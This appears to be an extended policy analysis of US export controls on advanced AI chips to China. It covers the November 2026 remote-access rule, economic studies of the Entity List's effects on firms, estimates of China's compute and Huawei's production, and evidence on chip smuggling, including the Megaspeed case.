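The 25 percent is not one of these conditions. The government collects it as an import duty, under Trump's January tariff proclamation, when Nvidia's chips enter the United States on their way to China. The chips have to take this route because the BIS rule requires testing in the United States and allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States. A shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces presumed denial. A direct charge on the exports could have been challenged, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications.

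Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the policy change letting China buy better chips could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios fit a comparison of Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000, first with the H20 and then with the H200.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimate that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that pace, a gap of 23.6 times equals about six and a half years of progress, and a gap of 3.54 times about two and a half. The second figure looks realistic, since the H100, which has the same TPP as the H200, came out three years before the B300. An unchanged threshold also becomes stricter over time, because at that pace the best permitted chip falls behind the best available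 one by a further factor of about 1.6 each year.

These figures describe single chips, so they do not measure how far behind Chinese laboratories are. A licence policy also has no effect on computing power until the chips arrive.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent chips they could not buy. BIS advised in January 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent access to them to a laboratory in Beijing.

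BIS filed a rule against this practice on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. No licence is needed if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, but the exporter must still report the transaction.

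A separate rule, which applies worldwide, requires a licence if the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS defines significant as more than 12 million TPP in total, at one site or across several linked ones.

Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The Abilene campus was adding nearly four times that much compute every day in the second half of 2026. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which 760 such chips could complete in about five months. The threshold therefore prevents a Chinese laboratory from renting enough compute at one site to train a frontier model, but the laboratory could still rent enough to reproduce a good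 model from 2024.

BIS also tried to prevent some obvious ways around the rule. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later leases them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence at that point. Putting the chips inside a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule either, because BIS removed the usual allowance for products with only a small share of American content.

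Data centres that already sell this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they may "face future export restrictions". This threat should work best on operators that plan to expand, since those with all the chips they want have less to lose. It replaces a milder policy from May 2026, when BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

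The legality of earlier rentals is disputed. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's statements about past deployments as "significant but contestable", and Wiley reads the old rules as not barring remote access. Operators could face penalties for what they did before November if BIS's view prevails.

The licence requirement exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, which the Commerce Department considers less of a security threat, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). This helps Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which run shops or social networks and also develop advanced AI models, often on the same kinds of chips. The exemption's effect will depend largely on whether BIS can tell when a company uses a video recommendation system to train a language model.

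The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC's factories. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, and it has now narrowed how manufacturers can show this for designers it has not approved. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. AsiaOne reports that billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the old rule was unenforced.

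Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the new rule took effect. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BIS does not appear to have changed the rule since then, but it is open for public comment until 19 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

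### Whom the rules restrain and favour

The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the purpose of the November rule is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. The statement also commits the United States to promoting its technology around the world. The rule's individual clauses are a better guide to how the government balances these aims.

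| Clause | Who bears the cost | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds, 2022 and 2023 | Chinese chip buyers, and Nvidia through lost sales | No one by name |
| Protection of American supply, January 2026 | Chinese H200 buyers | American chip buyers |
| Testing in the United States, January 2026 | H200 exporters and their Chinese customers | The US Treasury, through the 25 percent duty, and American testing laboratories |
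| Licences for five countries, November 2026 | Data-centre companies there without an American parent | American companies operating there |
| Limit on remote access, November 2026 | Chinese AI developers and the data centres that serve them | No one by name |

The rules mainly hold back restricted foreign rivals. The clauses that favour American companies mainly protect what they already had. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence, as it could before November, so the exemption does not let it build any sooner. It may still win customers from local competitors that now have to wait for licences. It probably can't win large Chinese customers, because the exemption covers the five-country requirement but does not seem to cover the limit on remote access.

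The clause protecting American supply comes closest to speeding up American developers. Compared with unrestricted sales to China, it would bring some chips to American buyers sooner. But under the earlier near-ban, those buyers did not have to compete with China for H200s at all, so compared with that policy, the clause only limits what they lose.

The revenue clause gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, because it earns nothing from chips it refuses to license. That incentive works against the original purpose of the controls. At the reported offer price of $27,000 per H200, sales of 100,000 chips would bring the government as much as $675 million.

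There is also no single intention behind these rules. BIS normally drafts them and asks other departments for comments, but its press release attributes the November rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced it to publish. Trump has threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings with China, so bargaining may explain some of the timing.

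### The case for and against tighter rules

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as a sign that America was serious about closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, expected it to affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List, which several agencies had wanted to do with Megaspeed. That seems right, because a listed company can pass its business to another firm, while the new limit applies to any data centre that serves Chinese customers on this scale.

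Among AI developers, Anthropic has been the most prominent supporter of strict controls. In April 2025 it backed the AI Diffusion rule and asked the government to reduce the number of chips that buyers in middle-tier countries could get without a licence. It argued that computing power largely determines who can build the most capable models, and that these models will matter for national security. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in strict controls, because it competes with Chinese laboratories that sell cheaper models or give them away, and it needs the same scarce chips that they would buy.

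Nvidia strongly opposed the AI Diffusion rule and declined to comment on its successor. Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied Trump to keep controls loose, arguing that American companies would help counter Chinese rivals by competing abroad. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in loose controls, since China accounted for $17 billion of its sales in the year to January 2025, about 13 percent of the total.

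Governments that host the data centres have their own interests. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Singapore was discussing the details of the new rule with American officials. Singapore said it did not condone companies that used their association with it to get around other countries' laws. It could lose business if licences are slow, but it could lose more if Washington saw it as a route for diverted chips.

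Chinese demand so far is weak evidence on whether Nvidia is right. Bessent reported few orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. But Beijing has held back purchases, so the few orders may not reflect what Chinese developers would choose.

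## Statistical studies of firms hit by export controls

Economists have tracked Chinese firms before and after export controls took effect to try to measure how far the controls restrained them. Most of these studies cover older or broader controls than those on AI chips, and their results conflict. Some groups of firms did more research after a control and others did less, while firms on the Entity List appear to have shrunk.

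Most of these studies use difference-in-differences, which compares firms that a control hit with similar firms that it did not:

effect = (change in affected firms) − (change in comparison firms)

Suppose the affected firms filed 10 patents each before an export control and 18 after it, while the comparison firms went from 10 to 14. The estimated effect is 8 − 4, or 4 patents per firm. Without the comparison group, a researcher would attribute all 8 extra patents to the export control, although half of the increase came from whatever was raising patenting throughout the country.

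The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the export control. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before the control took effect.

### The 2007 rule on military end use

A good comparison group is hard to find because governments don't choose their targets at random. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) finds one using a June 2007 American rule that required exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that looked risky.

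BIS had listed 77 product groups in its draft of the rule in 2006, then dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu and colleagues compared firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only dropped ones. They followed about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013. In simplified form, their equation is

outcome = β × (affected firm, 2007 or later) + firm effect + county-and-year effect + (earlier traits × year) + error

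β is the estimated effect of the rule. The firm effect controls for permanent differences between firms, and the county-and-year effect controls for local booms and policies. Including earlier traits, such as sales growth and past patents, allows firms that were already growing or inventing quickly to have a different trend over time.

The rule did cut off supplies. Compared with the other group, affected firms imported 89.5 percent less of the restricted goods from the United States and 55.4 percent less from the world as a whole, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms then put more effort into research:

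| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Inventors named on a patent application that year | +30.4% |

Patents on unrelated subjects rose by 41.6 percent, so the firms seem to have done more than develop replacements for what they could no longer buy. But the rule also reduced their sales by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent.

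Chinese companies that made the restricted goods themselves increased their related patents by 361 percent, but from a very low base. The estimate implies a rise from about one such patent a year for every 50 companies to one for every 11.

The main weakness is that BIS did not drop the 18 product groups at random, but considered their military usefulness, how much the United States exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere. Electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, was the largest category among the restricted goods, while optical and surgical instruments were more prominent among the dropped ones. If Chinese electronics firms were about to start patenting more anyway, the method would overstate the rule's effect. The two groups' research and patenting did not diverge before 2007, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

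When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a closely similar one, the increases in patents and inventors remained statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending did not, so chance could plausibly explain it. In a further test on a much smaller sample, only the increase in related patents was significant on both measures.

The estimate for suppliers warrants more caution because records of which firm supplied which began only in 2014, and the researchers assumed the same links had existed earlier. A company that won customers after 2007 by inventing a substitute would therefore be counted as a supplier all along, which would exaggerate the effect.

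### Chinese firms on the Entity List

Studies disagree on how the Entity List affects innovation at the companies BIS puts on it. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found that companies filed fewer patents after they were listed. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that they filed many more. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no change in research spending. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that revenue fell by more than half.

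| Study | Firms on the Entity List | Period | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Up to 182 patenting firms | 2006–2021 | Firms in the same sector with similar earlier patenting | Patents −9.9%, or −14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 publicly traded firms | 2017–2022 | Other publicly traded firms outside finance, unmatched | Patents +66% |
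| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT firms | 2015–2022 | One similar firm for each | R&D spending unchanged, assets −6%, subsidies +23% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 public and private firms | 2012–2024 | Similar firms in the same industries | Revenue −58%, jobs −33%, assets −36% |

Cao and colleagues measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it within three years. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors before BIS listed them. Firms without American partners filed more patents overall than before. This suggests that losing contact with American researchers hurt patenting more than losing American components did. Firms with the largest patent portfolios in their industries suffered less.

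The lost partnerships may also be explained by the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that the US Justice Department began in 2018 and that may have frightened American researchers away from Chinese partners. The World Bank researchers controlled for events that affected a whole industry in a given year, but this would not fully remove the effect of a campaign that mattered most to firms with American partners.

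The large increase that Zhang and colleagues found is less reliable. They treated being put on the Entity List as an accident that firms could not foresee, and did not match the 30 listed firms with similar unlisted ones. But BIS picks companies partly because their technology is advanced, and these firms typically filed about 23 patents a year before they were listed, against 6 for the rest. The researchers controlled for size, age and several other traits and found no significant difference in earlier trends, but 30 firms are too few for that check to be very reassuring. The 66 percent is also a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The usual conversion gives an increase of about 94 percent, which is hard to believe as the effect of losing suppliers.

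Several studies measure research by R&D intensity, a firm's R&D spending divided by its assets or income. Hayakawa and Yang point out that this ratio can rise when a firm does no extra research. A company that has 100 million yuan of assets and spends 10 million yuan on research has an intensity of 10 percent. If its assets shrink by 6 percent and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 10.6 percent. This may explain part of the 16.58 percent increase in R&D intensity that Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, attributed to the Entity List. Hu and colleagues also found that spending itself rose, but according to Hayakawa and Yang they did not correct for how the American government selects firms.

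Hayakawa and Yang also separated firms by licensing policy. Firms whose suppliers could get licences case by case built up inventories, presumably in case the rules became stricter. Firms facing a presumption of denial received more subsidies. Either the inventories or the subsidies could have kept research going. However, the results cover little more than the first year after listing, and the fall in assets was not significant under a second method.

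Albertson and colleagues report much larger financial losses. Revenue was 35 percent lower in the first year and 82 percent lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms that BIS listed before 2020. Restricting what a company can buy would not normally cut its sales so sharply. The researchers suggest that a listed firm's products may get worse without American parts, customers may see the firm as a risk, or it may be unable to fill its orders.

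These losses are hard to reconcile with Hayakawa and Yang's finding of no significant change in income. Differences in timing may explain some of the gap, and publicly traded companies may find it easier to get state support and credit. But even the first-year fall was 35 percent, so at least one of the two samples is probably unrepresentative of Chinese firms on the list.

Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that the Entity List shrinks firms without generally driving them out of business. But their sample provides little evidence about failure, because it includes only firms with at least three years of data after listing, which leaves out any that closed quickly. It covers 149 firms, about an eighth of the 1,227 Chinese entries they started with.

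The studies also could not detect whether a firm had moved its business to a new company with a different name. If it had, the old company's revenue would collapse while the same people carried on at the new one. Successful evasion would then appear in the statistics as a large slowing effect of the controls.

Difference-in-differences can also overstate the harm when customers move to a Chinese competitor in the comparison group. If a firm on the Entity List loses 20 million yuan of sales and the competitor gains them, the estimated loss is 40 million, although total sales in China have not changed. These estimates are therefore better evidence that the Entity List hurts listed firms than that it slows China as a whole.

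### Why the results differ

The 2007 rule covered certain goods for military users anywhere in China, and wary exporters held back more than it required. Many buyers lost their supplier at once, so a Chinese company that developed a substitute could expect plenty of customers. When BIS puts one company on the Entity List, its competitors can often still buy American goods, so a potential Chinese supplier gains only one customer. The listed company may lose research partners and customers as well as components.

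The thresholds for AI chips are closer to a product ban because they apply to every buyer in China, so the 2007 results may be a better guide than the Entity List studies to how Chinese chip designers respond. The 2007 results are a poorer guide to AI laboratories, which need large numbers of finished chips now. Filing patents doesn't replace those chips, and a more inventive supplier helps a laboratory only once that supplier can manufacture in volume.

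Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count patents. Liu and colleagues used Chinese patent office records and included utility models, a simpler kind of patent for practical improvements. Cao and colleagues used PATSTAT, a worldwide database, and left utility models out. Cao and colleagues also found a significant fall in applications to foreign and international patent offices. A firm that expects to lose foreign customers has less reason to seek protection abroad, so some of that fall may reflect lost markets instead of weaker research. Copying doesn't seem to explain the increase after 2007, since Liu and colleagues found that patents that passed examination rose too.

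Subsidies make the results harder to interpret. If the Chinese government subsidizes a company because the United States has restricted it, the resulting research is a consequence of the control, although Chinese taxpayers pay for it. If the company would have received the subsidy anyway because it works on chips or AI, the estimated effect of the control wrongly includes the effect of Chinese industrial policy. Both probably happen. Hayakawa and Yang found that firms already receiving larger subsidies were more likely to be added to the Entity List.

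Patent counts and research budgets don't measure whether a company has caught up technically. Huawei, which BIS added to the Entity List in 2019, raised its R&D spending from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022. Some of its work went into an operating system to replace the Google services it had lost. Statistics count that work as innovation, but much of it only restored what the company had before. Han, Jiang and Mei conclude that technological decoupling increases patenting but not profits.

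The important results for chips are their speed, their cost and the share that work when they leave the factory. A chipmaker could double its patents without improving any of these. AI laboratories often publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them, and a patent count is almost no guide to a model's capability. An export control could therefore increase patenting and still delay a developer by a year.

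### What controls cost American companies

Controls also take customers away from the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studies American suppliers whose Chinese customers had appeared on the Entity List or one of two similar lists. It compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but not to the restricted customers.

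Around export control announcements from 2010 to 2022, the share prices of 156 affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also declined relative to similar companies, but their capital investment did not fall significantly.

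The suppliers withdrew from China more than the rules required. They became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end a relationship with a Chinese customer that was not on any list, and they formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships there. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared their goods would reach restricted firms through other buyers. A control on one company can therefore slow others that the government has not named.

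In the following three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries. The data record which companies trade with each other but not how much, so they would not show whether existing American customers bought more. The fall in revenue suggests that any such purchases did not make up for the loss. The report concludes that export controls may need to be combined with policies that increase domestic demand for the same products.

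This is evidence against the idea that a restriction automatically helps companies at home, but it may not apply to AI chips in 2026. Most of the data come from before the current shortage, in which Nvidia has had other customers waiting for the capacity it did not use for China. A supplier of ordinary electronic components in 2019 did not have other customers waiting to replace its lost sales to China.

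Cao and colleagues tested whether the Entity List increased patenting by American firms. They compared firms working in the same technical fields as sanctioned Chinese companies with firms in other fields, and found no significant change overall. American firms that had previously worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents, which suggests that some lost useful partners.

Suppliers outside the United States benefited most clearly from the controls. Chinese companies on the American lists found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Crosignani and colleagues give the example of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto chips. Restricted Chinese firms bought more of its equipment until, several years later, the Dutch government limited the sales under American pressure.

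*The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses monthly export data from countries involved in making chips. After the US imposed its controls, US chip exports fell significantly, while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported significantly more chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories may have been replacing American machines, or stockpiling before other governments imposed controls. In either case, the equipment could help China make more of the chips it could no longer buy, and the sales went to companies the US government had not intended to help.

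Lower sales could eventually reduce American research, since chipmakers fund much of it from revenue. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined 30 chip companies and found no substantial harm to innovation. That fits the New York Fed's finding that capital investment held up. But a study of so few companies could easily miss a moderate effect, and money from the AI boom may have masked one.

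ITIF, which supports selling H200s to China, has estimated a much larger loss. It simulated full decoupling from China, which no American government has imposed, and found that American chip companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year. That is about four and a half times Nvidia's total Chinese sales in the year to January 2025, so the estimate is of little use for judging what the existing controls on AI chips cost.

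### The lack of data on AI developers

None of these studies reports separate results for companies that train advanced AI models, although some samples include software and IT companies and BIS has put AI firms on the Entity List. The studies also do not measure how much compute a company had or how good its models were.

The periods studied are also a problem, because BIS introduced its thresholds for AI chips only in October 2022. Liu and colleagues' data end in 2013, Cao and colleagues' in 2021, and those of the other two Entity List studies of research and patenting in 2022. Albertson and colleagues have data up to 2024, but they require three years of results after listing, so they cover only firms that BIS listed by 2022.

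More recent data would help but would not provide a comparison group. The chip thresholds apply to every AI developer in China, so no similar Chinese developer escaped them. Researchers could compare developers that had stockpiled chips with those that had not, although the ones that planned ahead may also have been better run. American developers would be a poor comparison because they may receive the chips that China is denied, and a difference-in-differences estimate of China's loss would then include their gain.

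## Estimates of chip supply, smuggling and the lag of Chinese models

Because the chip thresholds applied to every Chinese AI developer, analysts have counted the chips in China and estimated how each batch got there instead of comparing firms. These rough counts suggest that China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute and that smugglers supplied a large part of it. The best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones, so the lag in models is not proportional to the shortage of chips.

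### Adding up China's compute

Chinese developers import some chips legally, buy others from Chinese designers such as Huawei, and rent computing time abroad. Smugglers bring in chips that American rules forbid. Some Chinese chips contain parts that foreign factories made for intermediaries, apparently without knowing who the real customer was.

The table adds up the AI chips China owns. It starts from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The paper's figures also imply that legal imports and Chinese production had supplied about 1.2 million by the end of that year.

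| Source | Held at the end of 2025 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 580,000 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia chips sold legally (H20, then H200) | 220,000 | 90,000 |
| Other Chinese chips and earlier legal imports | 400,000 | 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Unknown |
| Total | 1.9 million (1.5 to 2.8 million) | 1.2 million, plus smuggling |

Several of these entries are simple calculations. Huawei's 2025 figure covers about 910,000 chips made since late 2024, with each Ascend 910C counted as 0.76 of an H100 and each older 910B as 0.38. The 2026 figure for other Chinese designers assumes that Huawei makes four-fifths of China's AI compute. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne. That would buy about 90,000 H200s at the reported offer of $27,000 each.

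China would therefore own about 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, not counting chips smuggled that year. That is roughly three times the capacity of the Abilene campus. The ranges in the table reflect only uncertainty about smuggling, so the total uncertainty is larger.

The total could rise quickly if Beijing allowed more imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November. Importing them would add a fifth to China's stock. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16 billion, so either most of them were not part of that quarter's sales or the anonymous sources overstated the number.

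*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up supply and reached a similar total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article reached the same number from demand, by estimating how many chips China would need to train its models and answer its users' questions. But the match depends on an assumption about how much of their capacity Chinese companies use. According to ChinaTalk, the work itself needs only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and the article gets to 2.8 million by assuming that companies use 20 percent of their total capacity. At 30 percent, the total would be 1.9 million.

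None of these totals include rented chips. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's own compute. China owned 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so renting could have added over 1.1 million, probably more than smugglers had brought in. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the actual amount. Most of this renting was legal until the rule of November 2026, so before then the controls on chip sales slowed Chinese developers less than their own stock of chips would suggest.

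Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips.

### Memory, lithography and Huawei's output

Export controls hold back Chinese chipmakers, and Huawei is far from replacing much of what Nvidia can't sell. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are also much faster, Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Under the assumptions most favourable to Huawei, the figure rises to 6 percent.

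Forecasts of Chinese chip production vary a lot. The Institute for Progress's January figures implied that all of China would make the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s in 2026, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone.

An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculations, and memory that feeds it data. Export controls affect both. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a logic die. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, therefore fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC also has to repeat some printing steps, which adds cost and defects. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's advanced dies worked, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

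But SMIC can make enough logic dies for Huawei, although they are slow. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research firm, estimates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies, out of SMIC's total advanced capacity of about 60,000 in 2026. Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began to produce in quantity only in 2026. Under the minimum rule, memory is Huawei's binding input, so an export control on memory has a larger immediate effect than one on lithography.

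Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM into two parts:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

In 2026, Nvidia's chips provide roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei's, because Nvidia makes about 73 times as many and each is about 2.7 times as powerful. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in the number of chips should shrink to about 11 times because CXMT will make much more memory, but each Nvidia chip should be about 9 times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's total output would then be about 1 percent of Nvidia's.

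Huawei has done better than this in 2026 because it still has foreign memory. Chinese firms bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the months before the American controls of December 2024. Chips that use this stockpile or smuggled memory provide about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026, calculated by multiplying Epoch AI's chip counts by each chip's speed. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year. The memory control will therefore have much of its effect two years or more after BIS introduced it.

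With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple. This scenario may be too pessimistic about Huawei. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory that CXMT already makes in large amounts, and Huawei could keep making these chips, although its published plans don't include them. They are less suited to the stage of inference that constantly reads from memory. More smuggling would also raise Huawei's output, but even with ten times its domestic supply of HBM, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

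Foreign factories also made many of Huawei's logic dies. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that TSMC produced more than 2 million of them for intermediaries after the controls took effect, enough for up to a million 910C chips, which use two dies each. TSMC stopped the shipments, reported them to the authorities and maintains that it complied with the rules. The table lists these chips as Huawei's own production, so it overstates the strength of China's industry and understates the effect of evasion.

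Export controls explain only part of Huawei's weakness, because TSMC and the Korean memory makers were already ahead of their Chinese competitors before 2022. Without the controls, though, Huawei could have bought from them, as Nvidia does. Its purchases through intermediaries and its rush to stockpile memory suggest that it would have. Huawei's case is the clearest evidence that a control has slowed a restricted rival, although it concerns a chipmaker rather than a developer of AI models.

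### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI combines two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first counts chips that left legitimate suppliers and then either disappeared or, according to prosecutors or journalists, ended up in China. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells. The median estimate through 2025 is 530,000 H100-equivalents with the first method and 700,000 with the second.

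The first method depends heavily on what share of smuggling the authorities and journalists have found. The known allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these chips reached China and investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 564,000. If they have found 80 percent, it is 176,000, and if they have found 10 percent, it is 1.4 million. Epoch AI considers any share from 10 to 80 percent plausible and bases its middle value of about 25 percent partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. AI chip smuggling may be easier to detect than either, since few companies can explain an order for thousands of servers.

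Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the 282,000. In one, the Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China. The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth arrived, but other passages suggest that prosecutors think at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. No court has ruled on these charges. The other case involves Megaspeed, which denies all the allegations. By contrast, a plea deal supports one of the smaller cases, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

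Earlier estimates were somewhat lower than Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model, so the earlier estimates do not independently confirm Epoch AI's.

Trade records provide a separate check. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would buy about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the two large cases. Importers have little reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. But two countries' trade figures often differ for reasons unrelated to smuggling,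 such as when one records where goods were made and the other where they were shipped. Some of the same chips may also appear in the criminal cases, so adding the two figures could count them twice.

There is much less evidence about final users. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These records confirm that restricted chips reach Chinese buyers, but they do not help determine whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million.

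Smuggling grew as the rules became stricter. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rises from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. For part of 2025, the American government barred sales of the H20, which Chinese buyers had been able to buy legally, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in about three months. Faster smuggled chips were also becoming available, so the ban explains only some of the increase. The increase still suggests that smuggling replaces some of the chips that stricter rules keep from Chinese buyers.

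### The Megaspeed dispute

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspectors found about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed is suspected of sending chips to China because of the remaining 50,000. Epoch AI's estimate of how many it sent ranges from none to all of the alleged amount.

Megaspeed says there is "no evidence" that it broke export rules. In a December 2025 statement, which it still stands by, it said BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and found no illegal transfers. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) also quotes Nvidia as saying the claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Singapore is separately investigating possible corporate fraud.

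The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement confirming a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed a month later. The Justice Department then took the lead.

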